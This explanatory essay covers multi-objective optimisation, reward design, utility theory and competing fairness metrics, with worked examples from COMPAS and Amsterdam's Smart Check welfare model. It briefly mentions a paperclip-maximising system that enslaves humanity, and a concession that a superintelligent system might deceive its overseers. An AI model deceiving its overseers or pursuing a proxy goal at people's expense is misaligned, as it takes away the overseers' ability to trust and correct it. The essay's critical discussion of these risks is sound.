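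Kloumann and Tygert (2020), in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, favour boundaries over objectives when people are uncertain or disagree. They compare this with the legal system, which forbids certain acts and leaves judges to resolve conflicts case by case. They make an exception when too many people push at the boundaries. That exception may cover much of machine learning, since an optimiser will go right up to a boundary whenever that improves its score.

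### Setting priorities before or after the search

We can reject some options without using weights or floors. One option *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of options that no other option dominates, so any switch from one of them that improves one aim worsens another. All three tutoring plans are on the frontier. A plan scoring (3, 4) would not be on it, because plan B dominates that plan.

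People who disagree about weights can still agree to reject dominated options, but this leaves much of the choice unsettled. Plan A is on the frontier even though it does nothing to help poorer pupils catch up. Kloumann and Tygert say that choosing between points on the frontier is itself the question of fairness that needs an answer. The frontier also tends to grow with the number of aims. With ten aims, an option stays on the frontier if it beats each rival on at least one aim.

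Someone therefore has to set priorities. In *On Values in Fairness Optimization with Machine Learning*, the philosopher Heather Champion (2025) distinguishes two approaches by when this happens. In an *a priori* approach, the decision-maker sets the priorities first and the search returns one solution. In an *a posteriori* approach, the search returns many solutions along the frontier, and the decision-maker picks one after seeing the trade-offs.

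Developers also have to choose a search method. They can guide the search with weights or constraints, repeating it with different settings if they want to map the frontier, or they can pursue all the aims at once and keep a list of the solutions that no other solution dominates. Champion argues that both methods reliably find solutions on the frontier. Her evidence includes tests by Liu and Vicente on income data, in which models had to predict salaries accurately and treat groups alike. Pursuing all the aims at once gave better results on parts of the frontier when the groups were men and women, while a constraint-guided search gave better results on parts of it when the groups were races.

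A guided search is usually the quickest way to find one solution, while the alternative is better at mapping the whole frontier and updating it as new data arrive. Weights can map the frontier badly because evenly spaced weights need not give evenly spaced solutions. If the school's staff tried eleven values of w from 0 to 1, they would get plan C five times, plan A five times and one tie between them, and might conclude that no compromise existed.

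According to Champion, setting priorities first suits decision-makers with clear requirements, and seeing the frontier helps those who are unsure. The frontier may reveal a *knee*, a point beyond which a small improvement on one aim requires a large loss on another. The 60 per cent bus network is a knee, because the previous ten points of access cost £1m and the next ten cost £3m. Some researchers suggest that decision-makers without firm preferences will find knees the most interesting solutions. But the knee depends only on what buses cost, so a council that cared enough about access would go past it.

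Officials who fix the priorities before they know who will gain also cannot adjust them later to favour particular people. However, they risk agreeing to a trade-off that nobody would have accepted after seeing the figures.

### "Reward is enough"

The tutoring example counts against weighted sums, but not against single numbers in general. The lower of a plan's two scores is also a single number, and plan B comes first when plans are ranked by it. The example leaves open whether some formula could capture everything a system should aim for.

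*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) makes the best-known case for relying on one number. It concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much *reward* as possible, with the reward at each step given as a single number. The paper's hypothesis is that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. For example, a squirrel that minimises its hunger needs perception to find nuts, planning to store them and memory to recover them. The main evidence is AlphaZero, a program that received a reward of +1 for winning a game of Go, −1 for losing and nothing before the end. It learned openings, tactics and endgames, which earlier researchers had treated as separate problems. Silver and colleagues say that a reward can combine several objectives by weighting them, or come from human feedback when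 the goal is hard to define.

The paper separates its hypothesis, which is about how abilities arise, from the older claim that a reward can represent any goal. It suggests that many different rewards would lead to similar abilities. For example, a reward of one point for each round pebble collected might lead a system to invent tools or found a company. Vamplew and colleagues compare this with a thought experiment in which a superintelligent system enslaves humanity to make paperclips. If a system can become highly capable by pursuing a worthless goal, its capability is not evidence that the goal was good. This problem does not arise for AlphaZero, because the rules of Go define winning, so its reward is the true aim and not a proxy.

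Vamplew and colleagues want systems to keep a separate reward for each aim. They argue that a single reward may exist in theory but be impossible to build. Someone can describe a squirrel as maximising "survival", but an engineer can't work out from this which reward would make a robot behave like a squirrel. They also expect people to get the rewards wrong at first, since philosophers disagree about ethics and priorities change over time.

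Their alternative is a cycle of review and adjustment. The system first learns a set of policies that covers different trade-offs, then follows the one that fits the current priorities. If overseers review the results and change the priorities, the system can switch to another policy without retraining. After a failure, it can also report which trade-off it made and what another would have led to, whereas a system with one reward can report little more than that its action scored highest. In one of the paper's examples, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. The system could detect that it has no information about which trade-off people want, then ask a human or shut down.

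These are good reasons to keep the aims apart for as long as possible. But the system still needs a rule for choosing a policy, and Vamplew and colleagues suggest a utility function, which gives each option a single value. Their proposal combines the aims at a later stage, where people can inspect and change how they are combined. They also concede that a superintelligent system might deceive its overseers.

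### What the utility theorem proves

A more general argument for a single number comes from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It concerns a person choosing between gambles and assumes four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.
- Continuity: if Y ranks between X and Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
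- Independence: mixing the same chance of a third outcome into two options does not change which one the person prefers.

If a person's preferences satisfy all four, there is a *utility function* u that gives each outcome a number, and the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected value of u.

The axioms also provide a way to measure u. Suppose the head teacher likes plan B best and plan C least. We can set u(B) = 1 and u(C) = 0, and ask the head teacher what chance of getting B, with C otherwise, would be as good as getting plan A for certain. If the answer is 30 per cent, u(A) = 0.3. This function ranks plan B first, which no weighted sum of the two scores could do, so a preference for balance is compatible with maximising one number.

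Giving one aim absolute priority is harder to capture in a single score. Vamplew and colleagues cite *lexicographic* orderings, which rank options on one aim, such as safety, and use a second, such as cost, only to break ties. If safety scores are continuous, no single number can represent this ordering. If both scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10, where a higher cost score means a cheaper option, the formula 11 × safety + cost reproduces it. But the formula fails once there are risks, because maximising its expected value would mean accepting a 5 per cent chance of losing a safety point in return for one point on cost. Lexicographic preferences between gambles violate continuity, so the theorem does not cover them. Few people hold such preferences consistently, though, since anyone who drives to save time accepts some risk of injury.

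The theorem shows that anyone who satisfies the axioms has a utility function, but it does not give a developer a practical way to write the function down. With ten aims and ten possible levels of each, there are ten billion outcomes to compare. The developer could shorten the task by assuming that the aims add up, but that assumption ruled out plan B. The outcomes may also include constructs that nobody can observe, so the system would still need proxies. Nor does satisfying the axioms make the preferences good, since a head teacher who only wanted to give places to friends' children could satisfy every one.

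Kloumann and Tygert go further and deny that real people satisfy the axioms. Their main example is the Allais paradox, which involves two choices. The first is between a certain $1 billion and a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 billion, a 10 per cent chance of $2 billion and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The second is between an 11 per cent chance of $1 billion and a 10 per cent chance of $2 billion. Most people take the certain $1 billion in the first choice and the 10 per cent chance of $2 billion in the second.

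Let v₀, v₁ and v₂ be the values of nothing, $1 billion and $2 billion. The first choice implies that 0.11v₁ > 0.10v₂ + 0.01v₀, and the second implies the reverse, so no utility function fits both.

They also describe someone who prefers Princeton to Stanford, Stanford to Yale and Yale to Princeton. This can happen if the person compares each pair of universities on several criteria and prefers the one that wins on most of them. Defenders of the axioms usually reply that such a person would pay a little to exchange Yale for Stanford, then Stanford for Princeton, then Princeton for Yale, and end up poorer with the same university. On this view, the axioms describe how people should choose, so evidence about how they actually choose is not an objection. The reply is reasonable, but a designer still has the problem of consulting people whose actual preferences do not fit any utility function.

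Incommensurable values raise a different difficulty. The head teacher may be unable to say whether plan A is better than plan C. If the two were equally good, a slight improvement to plan A would make it the better one. If the head teacher still can't choose after such an improvement, neither plan is better and they are not equal either. These preferences violate completeness, and a single score cannot represent them because two numbers are always either equal or unequal, with one larger. The school still has to pick a plan, and its choice will seem to imply an exchange rate between the values even if nobody believes that one exists.

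### Aims that change with the context

The right weighting of the aims may also differ between situations. Zhou, Chen and He (*Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, 2026) study this problem in AI assistants, which must consider helpfulness, truthfulness, privacy and other aims. They argue that many failures happen because the system pursues the wrong aim for the situation, and that a more accurate score would not prevent them.

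Suppose an assistant can either summarise a medical file or refuse, and each response has a score for helpfulness and one for privacy. The request might come from the patient's doctor or from the patient's employer. If the scores are the same in both cases, any fixed weights will rank the responses the same way both times. But the assistant should help the doctor and refuse the employer, so every choice of weights gives a wrong answer in one of the cases.

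The proof depends on the scores being the same. A better privacy score would take account of who was asking, and one set of weights might then be enough. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and say that scalarisation is not impossible in principle. They think the hard part is deciding which facts about the context matter and which constraints apply as a result.

They also propose a test that developers can use to check whether a single score is good enough. The score should rank responses in nearly the same order as human or institutional judgement, and the responses it selects should rarely break a constraint. Both should remain true when conditions change or people try to trick the system. Computer code that has to pass a set of tests is a likely candidate for a single score, and medical advice is a less likely one. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment that applies the test.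 Applying it would also require a human judgement to compare the score with, and where experts disagree, somebody would have to decide whose judgement to use.

### Several metrics in place of one

Thomas and Uminsky recommend that organisations stop looking for one score. The published version of their paper recommends using a slate of metrics, commissioning outside audits, combining the numbers with qualitative accounts, and involving the people affected. The hiring rate alone is a poor guide to a technology company's record on diversity, because new recruits may soon leave. Thomas and Uminsky would add figures on promotion, retention and company ownership, and would listen to employees' experiences. Qualitative accounts matter because nobody can predict everything that users will experience, or which metrics would detect it.

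A slate of metrics is also harder to game. Thomas and Uminsky cite the law firm Clifford Chance, which used to base bonuses on billed hours but switched to seven criteria, including quality of work, mentoring and service to clients. A lawyer could bill more hours by working slowly, but would find it harder to game all seven criteria.

Using several metrics is difficult when they conflict. Thomas and Uminsky advise against combining a slate of metrics into a single score, but a bonus is a single sum of money. If one lawyer is an excellent mentor and another gives better service to clients, the partners have to weigh these criteria against each other to decide who gets more. They are still using weights, although the weights may now vary from case to case and may not be written down.

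In medicine, pursuing several aims without combining them into one score can work well. Kloumann and Tygert point out that doctors order many tests but do not combine the results into one health score. They try to bring each result into a normal range, and when they can't do so for all of them, they set priorities for the particular patient. Controlling insulin may come first for one diabetic patient, while blood pressure matters more for another who is at high risk of a stroke. Doctors can do this because they have long training and can examine the patient.

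An organisation that lacks comparable expertise may simply become harder to challenge when it uses a slate of criteria. For example, a lawyer at a firm with seven unweighted criteria could not tell whether her bonus was smaller because the partners thought her mentoring was poor or because they had decided mentoring mattered less that year.

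## Fairness metrics as targets

Fairness is often one of several aims that a system has to balance, and developers usually include it by turning it into a number. A *fairness metric* is a statistic that compares how a system treats different groups, or the errors it makes about them. Researchers have proposed dozens, and people who use different ones can reach opposite verdicts on the same system.

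COMPAS is a commercial tool that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated Black people high risk nearly twice as often as White people. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was right about equally often for both groups. Both claims were true. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that if high-risk ratings are right equally often for two groups that reoffend at different rates, the tool's error rates for those groups must differ.

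### Three metrics from one table

Suppose a court uses a model to flag defendants as high risk and later learns who reoffended. These are invented results for 600 defendants in each of two groups:

| Outcome | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, flagged (true positives) | 210 | 84 |
| Reoffended, not flagged (false negatives) | 90 | 36 |
| Did not reoffend, flagged (false positives) | 140 | 56 |
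| Did not reoffend, not flagged (true negatives) | 160 | 424 |

*Demographic parity*, also called statistical parity, requires the model to flag the same share of each group. The model flags 350 of the 600 people in group A (58 per cent) and 140 of the 600 in group B (23 per cent), so it fails this requirement.

*Equal error rates*, or equalised odds, requires the model to make each kind of mistake at the same rate across groups. The *false negative rate* (FNR), the share of reoffenders whom the model misses, is 30 per cent in both groups. The *false positive rate* (FPR), the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags, is 47 per cent in group A (140 out of 300) and 12 per cent in group B (56 out of 480), so the model fails this test too.

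*Predictive parity* requires the *positive predictive value* (PPV), the share of flagged people who reoffend, to be the same in each group. The model passes because its PPV is 60 per cent in both groups (210 out of 350 in group A and 84 out of 140 in group B). *Calibration* is a related condition that requires people with the same score to reoffend at the same rate, whatever their group.

### Why the metrics conflict

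Let p be the *base rate*, the share of a group that reoffends. It is 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B. In a group of n people, pn reoffend, and the model catches all of them except the share it misses:

true positives = pn × (1 − FNR)

For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so:

false positives = pn × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing by the (1 − p)n people who do not reoffend gives Chouldechova's identity:

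FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

For group A this is 1 × 0.667 × 0.7, or about 0.47. For group B it is 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.7, or about 0.12. The last two factors are the same for both groups, so the fourfold difference comes entirely from the base rates.

A better algorithm can lower the false positive rates, but it cannot make them equal across groups that also have the same PPV and false negative rate, unless everyone it flags reoffends. The court could instead give up equal false negative rates. If it wanted the same PPV and false positive rate in both groups, and left group B unchanged, the model could catch only 17.5 per cent of the reoffenders in group A, compared with 70 per cent in group B.

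Chouldechova analysed 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida. According to the records, 51 per cent of the Black defendants and 39 per cent of the White defendants reoffended within two years. Because these base rates differed and COMPAS satisfied predictive parity at any cut-off of 4 or higher on its ten-point scale, its error rates had to differ between the two groups. Label bias in the arrest records may account for part of the gap in base rates, but the identity holds for whatever outcome the records contain.

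Chouldechova also calculates how unequal error rates affect defendants when a high-risk rating leads to a harsher penalty. If a flag in the invented court added 12 months to a sentence, people who would not have reoffended would serve an average of 5.6 extra months in group A and 1.4 in group B. She notes that some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help, in which case a flag may benefit the person who receives it.

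### Whom each metric protects

The identity forces a choice between metrics but does not determine which one to prefer. That depends on which mistakes matter most and who suffers from them.

| Metric | What it equalises | Where it might fit |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Each group's share of a benefit or burden | Hiring and university admissions |
| Equal false negative rates | The risk that the system overlooks someone who needs help | Detecting a disease |
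| Equal false positive rates | The risk of a wrongful flag for someone who has done nothing wrong | Deciding whom to detain before trial |
| Predictive parity | How strong a piece of evidence a flag is | Advising an official who will treat every flag alike |

*Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) gives a medical example. If a model detects a disease in 90 per cent of sick patients in one group and 60 per cent in another, sick people in the second group are four times as likely to go untreated. Demographic parity would be a poor choice here, because a disease may be more common in one group. Chouldechova similarly finds demographic parity hard to justify for predicting reoffending, though she accepts it in hiring and university admissions.

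The case for a fairness metric can also depend on what happens after the decision. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) discusses bank loans, where such a metric might lead a bank to lend to more people from a disadvantaged group. Some of these borrowers would default and end up worse off than if the bank had refused them. In a substantial number of simulations by Liu and colleagues, this harm outweighed the benefit of wider access to loans. The article suggests judging fairness metrics by their effect on borrowers' finances, which is a moral position about what lending is for.

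### Levelling down

A parity metric measures the gap between groups, which is zero whether both groups do equally well or equally badly. The hospital in the medical example could therefore close its gap by detecting the disease in 90 per cent of both groups or in 60 per cent of both. With 100 sick patients in each group, the first option would find 30 more patients than the hospital does now, while the second would miss 30 more. A model that told everyone they were healthy would also achieve perfect parity, and for a cancer that affects fewer than 1 per cent of people, it would be more than 99 per cent accurate.

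Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, use *levelling down* to mean reaching parity by making a better-off group worse off without helping anybody else. The invented court could do this without knowing who will reoffend. It would leave group A's flags unchanged. In group B, it would cancel a random 18 per cent of the flags, then flag a random 42 per cent of the people whom the model had not flagged. On average, group B's false negative rate would stay at 30 per cent and its false positive rate would rise to 47 per cent, the same rates as group A's. The court would wrongly flag 168 more people in group B, and nobody in group A would be better off.

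Few officials would do this deliberately, but software can do something similar unnoticed. Fairness methods typically make one quantity equal across groups while preserving as much accuracy as possible. They may do this by improving results for the worse-off group, worsening results for the better-off group, or both. Mittelstadt and colleagues, citing tests of image classifiers by Zietlow and colleagues, say that many current methods make every group worse off or worsen results for the better-off groups.

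Lowering one group's figures can be defensible when it benefits another group. A company filling ten vacancies, for example, cannot hire more women without hiring fewer men. But missing more cancers in one group does not help patients in another. Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that several philosophical and legal defences of levelling down rarely apply in practice, partly because developers do not collect the evidence needed to support them.

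They propose *minimum rate constraints* instead, which set a level of performance the system must reach for every group. If the hospital had to detect 85 per cent of cases in each group, it would have to raise the 60 per cent figure, and lowering the other group's 90 per cent would not help it comply. However, reaching that level may mean more false alarms, or more tests than the hospital can afford. A minimum also does not fully prevent levelling down, because it would allow the better-off group's rate to fall from 90 to 85 per cent if that improved the model's overall accuracy.

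### Good results from unfair systems

A system can also pass a fairness test because the test compares the wrong groups. Suppose a model screens 400 people who did nothing wrong: 100 migrant women, 100 migrant men, 100 non-migrant women and 100 non-migrant men. It wrongly flags 20 of the migrant women, 20 of the non-migrant men and nobody else. The false positive rate is 10 per cent for women, for men, for migrants and for non-migrants, but it is 20 per cent for migrant women and zero for migrant men. Kearns and colleagues call this "fairness gerrymandering" (*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, 2018). Testing every combination of characteristics soon becomes impractical, since ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 groups, most of which will contain very few people.

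A developer who wants a good result can exploit this freedom. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) compares the practice with p-hacking, in which researchers run many analyses and publish the ones that look significant. A company might add or drop characteristics until the gaps disappear, or calculate several metrics and report the most flattering. The vendor of the invented court's model could truthfully advertise that its flags are equally reliable for both groups and that it misses reoffenders equally often in each. *Fairness Hacking* shows that both tricks work on real datasets, but not how common they are. It does not accuse either side in the COMPAS dispute of using them.

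Honest developers can mislead themselves in a similar way. Suppose a company trains 100 models, each with a true gap of 5 percentage points between two groups. The company measures each gap on test data, with a random error that has a standard deviation of 2 points. If the errors are independent, the best-looking model will appear to have almost no gap, and the company will choose it. The model will still have a 5-point gap when the company uses it on new people. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) introduced the name *D-hacking* for fairness results that don't generalise beyond the test data. Developers can guard against this by checking the chosen model on fresh data, as they already do for accuracy.

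### Equal treatment with unequal error rates

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies et al., 2023) makes the more basic objection that error rates are a poor guide to how a decision-maker treats people, because these rates also depend on how risk is distributed within each group.

A hypothetical court has perfectly calibrated risk scores. Every defendant has either a 60 per cent or a 10 per cent chance of reoffending, and the court detains everyone above 50 per cent. In group A, 300 people are high risk and 300 are low risk. In group B, 100 are high risk and 500 are low risk. The court treats people with the same risk identically, but its false positive rate is 31 per cent in group A and 8 per cent in group B. To equalise the rates, it would have to treat people with the same risk differently, for instance by detaining some low-risk members of group B.

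The police could narrow the gap without the court changing any of its decisions. If they arrested another 300 innocent, low-risk people from group A, the court would release them all, and these extra releases would lower group A's false positive rate from 31 to 18 per cent.

This is a strong argument against making equal error rates a target but a weaker one against measuring them, since a gap can still lead investigators to sparse data on one group, a difference in base rates or, as in the health-cost study, a faulty label. *Measuring the right thing* also keeps fairness metrics in use, partly because developers already have methods for building them into training. The objection assumes that a given score corresponds to the same actual risk for everyone.

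### Does fairness cost accuracy?

Critics often say that fairness constraints make predictions less accurate. There is some logic to this, since a constraint limits which models are allowed, and the best allowed model cannot score higher on the original objective than the best model overall.

Developers can usually find many models that are about equally accurate but make their mistakes on different people, a situation known as *model multiplicity*. Several legal scholars therefore want companies to search for *less discriminatory algorithms*, which perform as well overall with smaller disparities. Sceptics worry that such a search would never end, because the next model might always be fairer. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) addresses this concern with a statistical procedure that companies can use to show they have searched enough.

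In the conference draft *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, Cofone (2025) goes further and denies that any general trade-off exists. Accuracy normally means agreement with the label, and the label is only a proxy. If a company that used to overlook good female candidates trains a hiring model to find people who resemble its past recruits, a fairness constraint may reduce agreement with past decisions while selecting better employees. Cofone makes the same argument against the claim that fairness harms society by releasing dangerous defendants. The models predict rearrest, and he cites evidence that the police are more likely to arrest Black suspects than White ones.

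On his account, a trade-off arises only when three conditions all hold: the definition of fairness does not itself include accuracy, the label closely tracks the real aim, and the label is unbiased. He accepts that medicine can meet all three. If reliable biomarkers predict a disease, forcing the model to diagnose the same share of every group could make it miss sick patients.

The condition about definitions is the least convincing. Cofone argues that a metric such as equal error rates cannot conflict with accuracy because it compares how accurate a model is for each group. But accuracy can be equally low for every group, as it was when the court equalised its error rates by flagging people at random. His argument about biased labels is much stronger, although a constraint only corrects for a biased label if it pushes predictions in the right direction and by roughly the right amount. Cofone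 acknowledges that it might correct too little or too much. Judging whether fairness reduces accuracy in a particular case therefore requires evidence about the label.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam ran into many of these problems when it tried to build a fair model for detecting incorrect welfare applications. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published a joint investigation of the project in 2025. The MIT Technology Review story also appears on the Pulitzer Center's site as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

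Amsterdam had reason to be careful, because Dutch authorities had used an algorithm to profile parents who claimed childcare benefits and had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 of them of fraud. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. The city's caseworkers decided which welfare applications to pass to investigators, who could demand bank records and visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworkers' first screening, and hoped to investigate fewer people while finding more errors.

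The model used 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. The label was whether an application had been "investigation-worthy", which the city admitted was open to interpretation. Lighthouse Reports calculated four metrics for the original model:

| Metric | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
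|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong (1 − PPV) | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on three of these measures, but flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong. The city chose the *false positive share*, in the last row, because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly across groups. It rejected the share of flags that were wrong because it considered that measure too focused on the model's efficiency.

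The false positive share divides the number of people wrongly flagged by everyone in the group, whereas the false positive rate divides it only by those with nothing to investigate. The table implies that 47 per cent of the Dutch applicants and 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants in these data warranted investigation. If the model wrongly flagged 15 per cent of each group, it would meet the city's standard exactly, but an applicant with nothing to investigate would have a 28 per cent chance of being flagged if Dutch and a 37 per cent chance if not.

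In 2022 the city tested the model on earlier applications, with no consequences for the applicants. It wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 30 per cent more often than Dutch ones, people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14 per cent more often than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

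The data scientists corrected the model by reweighting its training data. Among the investigation-worthy cases, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the other cases, they did the reverse. This weakened the link between nationality and the label, and the gap in the false positive share almost disappeared. But the gap in the share of wrong flags grew, and the model became more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents, a group the city had not checked. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry still carries the city's pre-pilot claim that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics.

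The city then ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model in a 2023 pilot. According to Lighthouse Reports, the bias returned in the opposite direction. The model wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch applicants. It also led to more investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

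The threshold was probably too low, because more than half of the training cases were investigation-worthy, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent of people. Raising it would have reduced the number of flags. The change in the direction of the bias is harder to explain. Chance may have played a part, since 1,600 applications leave few wrongful flags in each group to compare.

The city's account is more favourable. Its research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the model seemed to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' evidence is more detailed, but it also came through the city. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that privacy law prevented officials from sharing individual records, so they ran the journalists' code themselves and returned the totals. The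 officials could not fully reproduce some of their own earlier results. On either account, the city could not show that the model was free of discrimination.

Welfare recipients' representatives had opposed the project long before the pilot. The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 recipients and advocates, heard the city's plans in late 2021 and called for an end to the experiment in March 2022. It objected to the use of age as a risk factor and to the lack of democratic control over algorithms. It also argued that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other variables but continued the project. Removing variables could address the complaint about age, but the complaint about proportionality would apply even to a model that treated every group identically, so no fairness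 metric could resolve it.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that reweighting by nationality could leave migrant women worse off even if migrants as a whole did better. In November 2023 he recommended ending the project. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped it, and the city council agreed the following April. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

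Some staff had wanted another year to improve the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on it, points out that by stopping, the city also chose to return to caseworkers whom its own tests had found to be biased. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agrees that the existing system discriminates and says the council had always said so. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the cost of living and the paperwork that recipients face. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, Hilde Weerts similarly argues for tackling the causes of discrimination instead of adding optimisation afterwards, and suggests that preventing fraud might be better than detecting it.

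De Zwart asks why the city does not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Such a system would still need a label and a fairness metric, but a false positive would lead to an unnecessary letter rather than a visit from an investigator.

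## Judging decisions by their effect on welfare

A fairness metric counts an unnecessary letter and an unnecessary visit from an investigator as one error each. Some researchers therefore propose judging a system by how its decisions affect people's lives, rather than by its accuracy or parity between groups. This requires estimating how each decision changes people's well-being and choosing a rule for weighing one person's gain against another's loss.

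### Accurate predictions and bad decisions

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, give the case against relying on accuracy. By *predictive optimisation* they mean using machine learning to predict an individual's future and then basing a decision about that person on the prediction. COMPAS qualifies, while a program that applies a hand-written rule for benefits does not. They reviewed 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 likely examples, and examined eight in detail. They describe seven recurring flaws:

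| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction need not lead to a good decision | A student who seems likely to drop out may be moving to another city, so extra support would achieve little |
| The label differs from the construct | Health costs in place of health need |
| The training data do not match the people being judged | Some courts use a risk tool trained on data with over ten times their own rate of violent reoffending, and detain too many people |
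| Social outcomes are hard to predict | The software company Epic claimed a score of at least 0.76 for its sepsis tool, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5, but a later study found 0.63 |
| Software cannot fix unequal performance between groups | Oregon withdrew a tool for choosing which families to investigate after criticism of racial bias in a similar one |
| Proper appeals use up the savings from automation | An applicant cannot effectively challenge a score that nobody can explain |
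| People adapt to the score | A proposed score for allocating kidneys would have favoured patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age |

The first flaw would remain even if developers fixed all the others. Kleinberg and colleagues argued that many policy problems need only a good forecast, like the decision to carry an umbrella, which depends on the rain but does not affect it. Wang and colleagues reply that they found no such policy problem. A lender that charges risky borrowers more can make them more likely to default, and a judge who sets higher bail because of a predicted crime can make that crime more likely.

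Sometimes a prediction is accurate only because of a treatment that a decision based on it might take away. One algorithm learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of returning to hospital. Their risk was lower because doctors more often put them in intensive care, where they got better treatment. A hospital that relied on the score to give them less care would remove the cause of their low risk.

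*All AI Models are Wrong, but Some are Optimal* (2025) makes a related point formally, for sequences of decisions in which each choice affects the next situation. The conditions under which a model leads to the best decisions differ from those for accurate prediction. The paper suggests including the aim of the decision in training, for instance through the loss function.

Wang and colleagues show what accuracy leaves out by imagining a state that replaces its minimum driving age with a model of accident risk. The state hopes to license 10 per cent more teenagers and cut their accidents by 15 per cent. But families can no longer plan when to buy a car, teenagers who pass start to think they are safe drivers and take more risks, and classmates bully those who fail. Testing the model on past accidents would not reveal these effects.

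Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence of every flaw in all eight systems. They chose the eight for their serious effects and wide use, so the finding may not extend to minor applications. In the 2023 draft, they call predictive optimisation "presumptively illegitimate" and want developers to bear the burden of justifying it. In the milder abstract of the 2024 journal version, they say that the concerns cause predictive optimisation to fail on its own terms.

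Defenders can answer that the alternatives are flawed too. Wang and colleagues themselves describe human judgement as noisy, costly and biased, and a minimum driving age is a crude risk score that uses only a date of birth. Choosing between these procedures means asking which one leaves people better off, and how to weigh the benefits to some people against the harms to others.

### How much the worst off should count

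A *welfare function* is a rule that combines the well-being of many people into one value. Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, describe two well-known ones. The utilitarian function, associated with Jeremy Bentham, adds up everyone's well-being, so a gain counts the same whoever receives it. The Rawlsian function, named after the philosopher John Rawls, equals the well-being of the worst-off person.

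A standard formula moves from the first towards the second as a single number, α, rises from zero:

W = Σ uᵢ^(1−α) / (1−α)

Here uᵢ is the well-being of person i, which must be positive, and Σ means the sum over everyone. The formula would divide by zero at α = 1, so log uᵢ replaces each term in that case.

Suppose a decision affects two people. The first option gives them well-being of 16 and 1, and the second gives them 7 each.

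| α | Welfare of (16, 1) | Welfare of (7, 7) | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 14 | (16, 1) |
| 0.5 | 10 | 10.6 | (7, 7) |
| 1 | 2.8 | 3.9 | (7, 7) |
| 2 | −1.1 | −0.3 | (7, 7) |

The two options tie when α is about 0.34. Each row's totals are on a different scale, so only totals in the same row can be compared.

The formula gives a small gain to someone whose well-being is u a weight of 1/u^α. At α = 0, the weight is 1 for everybody. At α = 0.5, a small gain to the person at 1 counts four times as much as the same gain to the person at 16, and at α = 1 it counts 16 times as much.

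Choosing α is an ethical decision. An official who uses 0.2 and one who uses 0.5 can agree about every consequence of the two options and still choose differently, and more data about the two people would not resolve the disagreement. A survey could show what the public prefers, but someone would still have to decide whether to follow that preference. A developer who adds up benefits has chosen α = 0, perhaps without realising it.

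Heidari and colleagues, whom Hu and Chen discuss, propose choosing from what Rawls called the original position, where people do not know who they will turn out to be. To someone in that position, the first option is a gamble with an equal chance of 16 or 1, and a person who dislikes risk enough will prefer a certain 7. This replaces a question about inequality with one about risk. The answers may differ, because people often accept gambles for themselves that they would not impose on others.

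### Closer parity with fewer benefits

Levelling down can leave every group with less. Suppose a bank approves loans for 60 of 100 applicants in group A and 40 of 100 in group B. A regulator demands a smaller gap, so the bank retrains its model, which now approves 50 in group A and 38 in group B. The gap has shrunk from 20 percentage points to 12, but both groups get fewer loans.

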